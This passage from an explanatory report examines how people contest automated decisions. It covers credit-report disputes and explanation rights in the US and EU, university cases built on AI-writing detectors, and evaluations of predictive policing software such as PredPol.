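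The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. It withdrew the first in May 2025 as part of a mass withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, which the National Consumer Law Center says did not reflect a judgment on the guidance itself. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons because the Act and Regulation B require it. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a similar circular in May 2026. This remains unconfirmed, since Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and the National Consumer Law Center's August 2026 discussion of the subject cites only the withdrawn circulars.

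A different change could matter more to refused applicants. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21, but left adverse action notices unchanged, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The test let applicants challenge a factor that hurt a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A recent immigrant can still find out that a short credit history led to a refusal, but now has a weaker basis for arguing that the factor is unfair to immigrants. Campaigners have sued to overturn the rule. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Applicants can still make such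 claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and about other loans under some state laws.

### Whether disputes correct the errors

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out how accurate credit reports were. In a study published in 2013, the FTC recruited 1,001 people who matched the public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped each person look for mistakes in their reports from the three big bureaus, 2,968 reports in all. Participants then disputed any mistakes that could affect their credit, and Fair Isaac recalculated their scores.

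About one person in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five got a bureau to correct something. Four in five of those who filed disputes had a report changed. Most corrections made little difference to the score, but about one person in 20 gained or lost more than 25 points on at least one report, and one in 250 gained or lost more than 100 points. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance.

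These figures depend on what bureaus agreed to change, so they leave out errors that bureaus refused to fix and may include accurate entries that were deleted because the furnisher didn't verify them. Disputing worked well for most people who tried it, but they had expert help and checked their reports only because the FTC had asked them to. Someone who gets a loan at a slightly higher rate may never think to check.

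Automation has also changed disputes. In 1996 Congress required the national bureaus to build an automated system for sharing corrections, and the bureaus now send disputes to furnishers through a network called e-OSCAR. The bureau reduces a letter like Dana's to a short code meaning roughly "not mine", sometimes with a line of text. The furnisher compares the message with its own records and sends back a coded reply. For years the network couldn't carry the documents people enclosed, so a furnisher might not see any of the evidence.

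A coded check is good enough for finding copying mistakes, such as a payment the bureau recorded against the wrong month. But if the furnisher's own records are wrong, the check can only confirm that the bureau copied them correctly. That was the likely outcome for Dana if the card issuer had mixed up its two customers.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit reports and similar files. The most common complaint was about incorrect information, and some people said that bureaus simply took the furnisher's word. Companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, and 51% with only an explanation.

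The rise in complaints doesn't prove that reports have become less accurate. One person can complain about four companies at once, and the CFPB also blames credit-repair firms, social-media advice and AI systems that write complaints. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints for suspected fraud, but a single bureau made more than 90% of those returns. Unless that bureau receives far more fraudulent complaints than the others, the bureaus must be using very different standards.

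The credit bureaus also differ in how often they confirm that someone had already filed a dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people said they had tried to fix the problem with the bureau before complaining. By 2024, Experian was confirming this about as often as people claimed it, while Equifax confirmed about 37% of the claims and TransUnion about 30%. The gap probably comes from how the bureaus keep records, since it's unlikely that people were truthful about one bureau and mostly wrong about the other two. The CFPB also found that bureaus had reused some replies, almost word for word, more than 1,000 times.

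Software now screens some objections too. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the CFPB has acknowledged that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which causes difficulties when people use ChatGPT to write them. The filter may stop many junk complaints, but it could also reject a complaint about a real error because its wording matches others.

The CFPB has tried to reduce complaints. Since February 2026 it has warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed it with the credit bureau, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026). It has also proposed a complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports. In August it stopped publishing people's accounts of their problems,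 saying they were unverified and often misleading. Its concern about misuse is reasonable, but outsiders will now find it harder to see how credit bureaus handle genuine disputes.

### Citron's theory of due process for software

Danielle Citron set out a broader theory in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law-review article about government software that cut off people's welfare benefits or put them on no-fly lists. The US Constitution requires due process from the government but not from private lenders, so borrowers needed statutes.

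Citron argued that automation weakens due process in several ways. People can't prepare a defence if the notice doesn't explain the computer's decision. A hearing may not help them if the official trusts the computer too much. And programmers can accidentally change a policy when they turn it into code, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained hundreds of incorrect rules.

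Citron wanted agencies to keep an "audit trail" of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain how far they relied on the computer, and agencies would have to test their software. The obvious objection is cost. American courts weigh the expense of a safeguard against what the person stands to lose and how much the safeguard would reduce errors. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine a program looks absurd when only a $500 benefit is at stake. She answered that a software fault affects everyone in the same situation. If 1,000 people have lost $500 each, the examination could recover $500,000.

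American credit law requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, which briefly explains one decision to the borrower. Borrowers can also dispute errors in their credit files, but this does little about faults in a lender's model that affect many people. A dispute can remove a mistaken late payment from one borrower's file, but it can't determine whether the model takes off too many points for late payments in general.

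### The European route

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

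In the case that became *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed negative information about her to the lender. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden saw that this left her with nobody to ask for a full explanation, because the agency denied having decided and the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

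The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 itself. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. An agency could still argue that a particular lender gives its scores little weight.

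The second case was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that saying more would reveal a trade secret. A court held in 2019 that this wasn't enough. But according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna authorities refused to enforce that decision, even though the agency had told her nothing new. An expert advised the next court that she needed the formula, her own data, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison.

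The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company can't just provide a complicated formula. It must describe in plain terms how it used the person's data, and showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests, according to a law firm's briefing, Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

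With this kind of explanation, Dana would have learned that she needed 195 points and would have got 205 without the late payments. An American notice would only have listed late payments as a reason. The European version is more useful, especially for a complex model, because it shows which correction would change the outcome. But people have waited years for it. The German woman first complained to the regulator in 2018, five years before the ruling, and in 2025 the Austrian woman was still trying to enforce the decision she won in 2019.

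### Did the rights make scoring fairer?

The best evidence that these rights helped borrowers comes from decisions they don't cover. A refused borrower gets a reason, a file to inspect and a deadline for the reply, but the ECOA doesn't require banks to give reasons when fraud-detection software leads them to freeze a customer's current account. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed, largely on the basis of such software. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the freezes dated from 2011 to 2016, so some customers waited over a decade for compensation. Account holders told the group that they often couldn't find out why they had lost access to their money.

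The duty to give reasons also restricts which models lenders can use. A lender that takes the duty seriously has to reject or replace any model it can't explain before anyone applies, which benefits even applicants who never read their notices.

On a less flattering view, these rights mainly made scoring acceptable. The 1970s laws gave lenders a legal reason to prefer statistics to loan officers' judgment, and Poon calls credit scoring a "handmaiden of oversight". A regulator could check that a lender had a sound scorecard and sent out its notices, and leave individuals to find the errors in their own files. After California passed a score disclosure law in 2000, Fair Isaac opened a website where people paid to see and monitor their scores, and advertised it during the 2003 Super Bowl.

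Enforcement of the FCRA's notice requirements is also weak. Consumer advocates say landlords often fail to send the notices, and many courts have held that people can't sue over a missing one. Someone who never gets the notice may not know there is a report to dispute.

Both views are partly right, but about different mistakes. The rights work fairly well when a record is wrong, the error leads to a refusal, and the person has time to dispute it. They do little for someone who unknowingly pays a higher rate because of an error, and almost nothing for someone whose record is accurate but whose score is misleading, such as the recent immigrants who repaid better than their scores predicted.

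Better notices won't help these people, who either get no notice or have nothing in their file to correct. The FTC found errors without waiting for complaints. A bureau could do the same by helping 1,000 people check their reports every year and tracing each error to the furnisher or procedure that caused it. Fixing the cause would also correct the files of people who never checked them.

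## What happened when students contested a software accusation

Students accused on the basis of an AI-writing detector can't ask for a false entry to be removed, as a borrower can with a credit file, because the detector scored wording they admit handing in. They have to respond with evidence of how they wrote the essay, which the software never examined. Some have succeeded, usually because the university had no other evidence or broke its own rules, but hardly any have proved that the software was wrong.

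### From flag to verdict

A case usually starts when an instructor sees a high score and reports the student to an academic integrity office. The office notifies the student, and an official or a panel decides whether the student broke the rules. Ohio State University resolved 1,148 misconduct cases of all kinds in 2024–25. Its panels have at least three members, including two faculty representatives and a student, according to its *Academic Misconduct Annual Report 2024 2025*. A student who loses can usually appeal within the university. After that, an American student can sue, and a student in England or Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education.

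Panels generally have to decide whether misconduct is more likely than not, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence California required in its bar exam cases. A detector score can seem to meet the lower standard. In the earlier invented example, 400 of the 495 flagged students had used AI, but a panel that relied on the score alone would also find the other 95 guilty.

Other evidence can separate the 95 from the 400. Suppose 90% of honest students can show convincing drafts, and only 10% of those who used AI can fake them.

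| Flagged students (invented) | Used AI | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Can show convincing drafts | 40 | 86 |
| Can't show them | 360 | 9 |

If the panel clears everyone who has convincing drafts, it wrongly punishes 9 students instead of 95, but it also clears 40 who used AI. The nine have no convincing drafts, perhaps because they wrote the essay in one sitting or saved over their earlier versions. They would suffer most if a university made accused students prove their innocence. The *Casework note* on AI complaints from the OIA, the ombudsman, puts the burden of proof on the university.

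### Drafts, files and oral exams

Programs such as Google Docs keep time-stamped versions of a document, which show whether the text was written gradually, with deletions and false starts, or pasted in all at once. William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, used his edit history to clear himself after GPTZero flagged his work in 2023, according to the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that helps students with essays. Version history isn't conclusive, since a student can retype an AI system's essay.

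Students can be punished for failing to produce a file. Yale's business school asked Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student, for the original of a 30-page exam that staff had run through GPTZero. Yale says he ignored its requests for months. A committee suspended him for a year for not being forthcoming, before it had decided whether he used AI. When he appealed, a dean told the committee to decide that question too, and it gave him an F. Rignol sued, and says administrators pressed him to confess falsely and withheld evidence. In May 2025 a judge refused to let him return before his suspension ended because he hadn't shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. That November the judge was still considering Yale's request to dismiss the suit, as Steele (2025) reported in *Yale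 Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*.

Many British universities hold an oral exam, or viva, to see whether the student understands the essay. An honest student may have forgotten the details, and one who used AI may have studied the essay beforehand. In one case summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university gave an international student zero after a poor viva. It hadn't shared its evidence beforehand, and the examiners never asked how the student had worked on the assignment. The OIA upheld the student's complaint and said the viva alone wasn't enough evidence.

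Another panel decided that a student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only mentioned looking up synonyms on Google, because English wasn't their first language. The university also hadn't asked for drafts, though its procedures required this, or considered whether Turnitin's detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. OIA told the university to reconsider the misconduct allegations, but thought its separate finding that someone else had helped the student too much was reasonable.

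### One case in three at Washington State

Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), Bill Davis, a vice provost, told instructors that even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. That figure is a little high because it assumes that humans wrote every assessment. If a tenth contained AI writing, there would be about 1,340 wrong flags. But Davis attributed a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, and other studies had put the rate higher, especially for second-language and neurodivergent students.

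Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before Davis's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The boards decided only that a score on its own couldn't prove the charge, so some of these students may have used AI. The university didn't give the number of cases, so there is no way to tell how many of the wrong flags led to a hearing.

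The university doesn't allow a detector's result to be the only evidence in a misconduct case. The boards followed that principle, but by then the students had already been accused and had gone through a hearing. Checking for other evidence when an instructor files the report would have spared them both. Students also couldn't see Turnitin's AI report, so they couldn't offer drafts before the instructor saw the score.

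Washington State cancelled the detector in February 2026 and kept Turnitin's text-matching checker. Davis warned instructors not to rely on their own suspicions instead, because even people who use AI regularly can mistake 4% or more of human writing for AI writing.

### The Adelphi ruling

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay on November 7, 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and his professor gave it a zero. Newby denied using AI when they met on November 20, but the professor reported him that day. Newby immediately sent written objections and results from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

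On December 3 the academic integrity officer held Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. Instead, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and the same officer turned him down within two days.

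In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and ask only whether a university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. The judge, Randy Sue Marber, found that the professor's email had undermined the charge, leaving it "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its code, and the officer hadn't considered the other detectors' results. Marber added that an appeal to the person who made the original decision wasn't meaningful.

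Marber didn't decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin was, although CBS News reported that the court had found that Newby didn't use AI. Newby's two 0% scores from other detectors were weak evidence, since many detectors often miss AI text. But Adelphi still needed to give a reason for accepting one detector's result and ignoring the other two.

If a court ruled that a detector was unreliable, every other student it had flagged could use the ruling. After a ruling against its procedure, however, a university can appoint a second official to hear appeals and keep using the same software. GradPilot tracked six American lawsuits over AI accusations, two of them about schools, and found no court that had ruled against a detector.

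### Cases the universities won

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but banned AI. All four graders became suspicious, and one put the questions to an AI program and saw similarities to Yang's answers. Yang replied with a 35-page denial. He had an advocate at a formal hearing, where both sides cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously concluded that he had probably used AI, and it expelled him.

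Yang complained that the university had put an AI-probability score in evidence, but the panel hadn't relied on detectors. It pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work and to his inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found substantial evidence for the decision, Brown (2026) reported in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*. A federal court had already dismissed a related suit, holding that the notice, advocate, hearing and appeal satisfied due process, according to LCW's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case*.

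Yang had a far better hearing than Newby, but better procedure doesn't make every piece of evidence reliable. The courts didn't test how well the graders could recognise AI writing, just as Marber didn't test Turnitin. The earlier reading experiment showed that people who seldom write with AI are bad at recognising its writing. The irrelevant sources were better evidence, because Yang could explain each one and the panel could check his explanation.

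An undergraduate at the University of Michigan is challenging a case built on instructors' judgement. In a suit filed in February 2026, she objects to "subjective judgments" and comparisons with AI-generated text, according to Michigan News Source's *AI on trial* (2026). According to GradPilot's account of the complaint, her instructor gave her outline to an AI system and treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof. If so, the comparison was nearly worthless, since any essay written from that outline would resemble hers. She also argues that instructors mistook traits linked to her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder for signs of AI.

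The university put her on probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. No court has decided whether she used AI or whether the university treated her fairly. In July 2026 a judge refused to let her sue anonymously, Reason reported. Rignol made the same request in the Yale case and also lost, so a student who sues to clear their name may have to make the accusation public.

Universities have a stronger case when a student admits using AI or cites sources that don't exist. One student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, but hadn't declared this on the submission form. The OIA rejected the student's complaint because the university had considered their notes and replies and followed its rules. Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written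 thesis with fabricated references.

An instructor can check a reference by looking for the source, much as with a text match, but a wrong reference can have an innocent explanation. In another English case, a postgraduate blamed the false references on careless notes and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university didn't explain why it disbelieved the student's explanation. After the OIA raised the problem, the university offered to reconsider the case.

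### Mass referrals at Australian Catholic University

Hearings are much harder to run well when there are thousands of them. Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in Bergin's *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025). ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" but gave no others. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, or roughly 1,500 if the documents were right.

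ACU took six months to clear one nursing student, identified only as Madeleine. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was partly why she missed out on one. Integrity officers asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has stopped. When a paramedic student whose essay the software had scored at 84% asked for further evidence against him, the university sent him a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

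ACU told Bergin that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents Bergin obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone, even though Turnitin warns universities not to penalise students on that basis. Both accounts could be partly true if staff dismissed such cases as soon as they examined them, but took months to reach them. ACU admitted that investigations had been slow, and one student got a letter citing high volumes and too few staff. At an hour each, 6,000 cases would take one person about three years full-time.

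ACU switched off the detector in March 2025 and told lecturers to attach supporting evidence to any referral, according to ACU's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025).

Contesting an accusation can be distressing even for students who win. In a survey of 22 Australian students who had faced misconduct allegations, more than half reported extremely severe anxiety, according to the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. The sample is tiny, and distressed students may have been more likely to take part.

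### What a fair hearing needs

Courts and the OIA have asked universities for similar things, but the OIA is more detailed. It expects universities to give the student the detector's report and all other relevant evidence before any meeting, and to weigh the score against drafts and other work. In one case, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with earlier ones but hadn't shared all of this evidence with the student. It also failed to consider the student's planning notes properly. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university cleared the student after reconsidering the case.

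A university also has to give reasons, or the student can't tell what to appeal against. Someone must then consider the student's objections, which didn't happen at Adelphi. Some internal appeals do work. Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F through one. In *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, the law firm Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's result only as a lead to follow up, and to let students challenge the detector's reliability at the hearing.

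The OIA published summaries of five students' complaints about AI accusations. It upheld two, partly upheld one and rejected one, and the fifth was settled. The OIA chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how often universities get such cases wrong. It receives few complaints about AI, perhaps because many universities respond to a first offence with teaching instead of a heavy penalty.

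### The universities' problem

These safeguards are hard to fault in any one case, but together they make it difficult to catch students who used AI carefully. A student who removes the false references and learns the essay before a viva may leave no evidence except the software's score. England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. They found that many assessments were unsupervised and that AI could do many of them well, sometimes in minutes (Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*).

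CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* bases its estimate on data from Turnitin's AI detector. If the estimate is roughly right, most flagged assignments did involve AI. But a flag doesn't prove misconduct, because the instructor may have allowed AI or the student may have disclosed using it. A university with vague rules can therefore lose a case even when its detector is right.

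Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism software, and Davis want universities to change their assessments. The University of Sydney allows AI in some work and keeps other assessments secure. This prevents many disputes, since students don't have to prove how they wrote an essay if AI was allowed or if someone watched them write it. But supervision takes staff time, and a two-hour exam can't replace every essay that takes weeks of research.

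## How police forces measured whether crime prediction worked

Police forces bought crime prediction software to prevent crime, but nobody can see a burglary that didn't happen because a patrol car was nearby. To measure prevention, a force has to compare places or days with the software to similar ones without it. Very few forces did this, and most of those that did ran trials too small or too messy to give a clear answer.

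### From federal grants to daily forecasts

*Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017) reports that William Bratton championed CompStat, New York's system for directing police with crime statistics, and brought the approach to Los Angeles when he became police chief there. In the late 2000s he began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies in 2009 to develop predictive models. In 2011 it funded programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and had RAND evaluate both.

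Police chiefs also had less money after the 2008 recession, and the software was supposed to help them get more out of the officers they had. Newspapers called it the future of policing, and Ferguson says the vendors helped create this excitement. In a 2012 survey of almost 200 police agencies, 70% planned to start or expand their use of predictive technology within two to five years. The first published randomised trial, from Shreveport, came out in 2014.

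Until then, forces relied mainly on before-and-after figures. In 2013, Atlanta tried PredPol, the best-known product, in two zones. Crime fell by 8% in one and 9% in the other while rising in the zones without it, and Atlanta then expanded PredPol to the whole city. But Atlanta had not chosen the two zones at random. Crime often falls after an unusually bad year, even without new software. Extra attention from commanders could also reduce crime, regardless of the software.

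### A model borrowed from earthquakes

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, in about 2010. It relies on the known pattern that homes near a recent burglary are at higher risk for a while, either because the same burglars come back or because the homes share a weakness, such as a dark alley. Aftershocks follow earthquakes in a similar way, and seismologists already had a formula for them.

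The software divides a city into boxes about 500 feet across and estimates each box's crime rate:

rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate comes from the number of crimes in the box over the past year. Each crime adds temporary risk. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the added risk fades.

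Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1, and a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year. Just after a burglary, the estimated rate doubles to 0.04 a day. A week later it is 0.03, and after a month it is almost back to normal. A second box with a background rate of 0.05 would rank above the first the whole time, even without a recent burglary. So the ranking can depend more on which places always have a lot of crime than on where burglaries happened recently.

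Every morning the software ranks all the boxes and puts the top 20 for each shift on a map. It uses reports of crimes and calls for help but not arrests, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of an expert workshop.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the aftershock model with crime analysts, the police staff who normally study crime maps. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, three more held stock in it, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial.

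To test accuracy, the researchers needed map boxes where the forecast hadn't prompted patrols, since a patrol might prevent the crime the software had predicted. In two divisions of the Kent police in England, officers never saw the boxes chosen by the software or by analysts. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers got the software's map on some days and an analyst's on others, and the researchers scored each method on the days when officers had the other map.

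| Division | Share of land inside the boxes | Crimes in the software's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. It also took less staff time, because the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing boxes. Older research had also found that formulas usually matched or beat experts.

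It's less clear how much the aftershocks contributed. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later. The software beat maps of the past three or seven days' crimes, but the researchers didn't test it against a plain count of the past year's crimes, which might have picked many of the same boxes.

A separate test in three Los Angeles divisions examined whether the software reduced crime. Over a total of 510 days, a daily random draw decided which of two kinds of map officers received. The maps looked identical, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Commanders asked officers to spend their spare time in the boxes marked on the maps and let them decide what to do there.

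The best-known result is that patrols using the software's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues based this figure on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, not on a comparison between software days and analyst days. On software days, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average amount of patrolling, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the estimated 58 if officers had spent no time in the boxes.

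The random draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, so crime may have affected patrol time in the boxes as well as being affected by it. On analyst days, the link between patrol time and crime was about half as strong as on software days and could have been chance. But the gap between the two estimates, 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67. The trial therefore doesn't show that patrols in the software's boxes prevented more crime than patrols in the analysts' boxes.

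Comparing the number of crimes on software days and analyst days makes better use of the random draw. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 software days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. Daily crime varies too much for these counts to rule out a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

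### The Shreveport trial

Shreveport's police built their own model instead of buying one. It used past property crimes, vandalism, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. The police grouped six districts by their level of crime and randomly chose three to receive the forecasts. Officers in all six districts worked overtime against property crime. Those in the forecast districts went to the predicted squares, and the others went where crimes had recently happened. The design was strong on paper because the forecast was the only planned difference between the groups.

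The trial ran from June to December 2012. Compared with the same months of 2011, crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and about 24 without them. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it could easily be chance. RAND calculated that a trial this small could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more. If the forecasts had cut crime by 7.4%, the trial would almost certainly have missed it.

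The police also didn't carry out the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the predicted squares, but never did. One commander had officers stop people for minor violations and ask them about local property crime, while another focused on truancy and drugs. Overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after the third month.

Over the first four months, crime in the two districts under the first commander was 35% lower than in their comparison districts. The difference was statistically significant, but RAND found it in an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Crime in the two districts also stayed down in September and October, after officers had cut their hours by more than half, then rose above the level in the comparison districts in November.

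Officers thought the programme had improved their relations with residents, who gave them more tips. They were less impressed by the forecasts. Even an accurate forecast can't do much good if it sends officers where they would have gone anyway, and the predicted squares hardly changed from month to month. When RAND's researchers rode along, officers said of a new map that they already knew where the hot spots were.

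### Few other trials, and an audit without data

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, reviewed research on place-based tools that combine several sources of data. Of the 161 studies left after screening, 155 only tested models or looked for patterns in old records. The other six tested a programme on the streets, and only three of those checked whether crime had moved to a neighbouring area (displacement). The Los Angeles trial isn't among the six because the review excluded tools that use only police crime data.

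Five of the six studies reported some success, but they have little in common. One was about traffic accidents in Nashville and had no control group. The studies of old records are even harder to interpret. Of the 134 that measured a model's accuracy, 130 reported favourable results. The reviewers attributed this partly to publication bias, since researchers are less likely to publish a model that failed.

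Philadelphia ran one of the stronger trials. Researchers randomly assigned areas to have marked police cars, unmarked cars, officers who were only told about the forecasts, or normal policing. Property crime was 31% lower with marked cars, but Jerry Ratcliffe, one of the researchers, told the National Academies workshop that this amounted to three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. The cars didn't reduce violent crime. The trial is modest evidence that a visible police car deters thieves. It can't show that the software chose better places than an analyst would have, because no cars were sent to places an analyst had chosen.

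The Los Angeles Police Department had used PredPol since 2011. In March 2019, the department's inspector general examined the software and concluded that its effect on crime couldn't be measured from the department's data, partly because the records of how long officers had spent in the flagged areas were too vague, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. During the trial, officers had logged each time they entered and left a flagged area, and the days when they used analysts' predictions had provided a comparison. Better logs alone wouldn't have allowed the audit to measure the effect, because a force that uses the software every day has no days without it for comparison.

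### What a hit rate below 1% means

In 2023 the news site The Markup published *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, which measured how often a crime occurred where the software had predicted one. It examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime, a box on the map and a police shift. Fewer than 100 of them matched a reported crime, which is under 0.5% overall, and the rate for burglary was 0.1%.

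Plainfield was a good place for this test because police there said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so officers acting on the predictions can't have lowered the hit rate by preventing crimes. But the hit rate is still weak evidence of how well the software forecast crime. The software made an average of about 80 predictions a day for the town, which never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day during the period, so on a typical day most predictions would have failed even with perfect foresight.

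The software that beat the analyst in Southwest had a similar hit rate. On its test days there, it marked roughly 4,680 boxes, and 46 crimes occurred in them, so at least 99% of the boxes had no crime of the kind it predicted. The hit rate also depends heavily on how long a period each forecast covers.

| Forecast | Length of forecast | Boxes where the crime occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, high-risk squares | one month | 25% |
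| Southwest, Los Angeles | 12 hours | at most 1% |
| Plainfield | about 11 hours | under 0.5% |

Shreveport's much higher figure covers a month. A square with a 25% chance of a crime over a month has only about a 0.5% chance in any 12-hour shift. When Shreveport's police also counted crimes within 400 feet of a high-risk square, their success rate rose from 25% to 68%. A vendor can therefore make a tool look more accurate just by forecasting for bigger areas or longer periods.

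The base rate matters here as much as it did for essays. If a hypothetical town is divided into 1,000 boxes and has two burglaries per shift, a box picked at random has about a 0.2% chance of a burglary. A tool that is right 1% of the time does five times as well as random picking, and one that is right 0.1% of the time does half as well.

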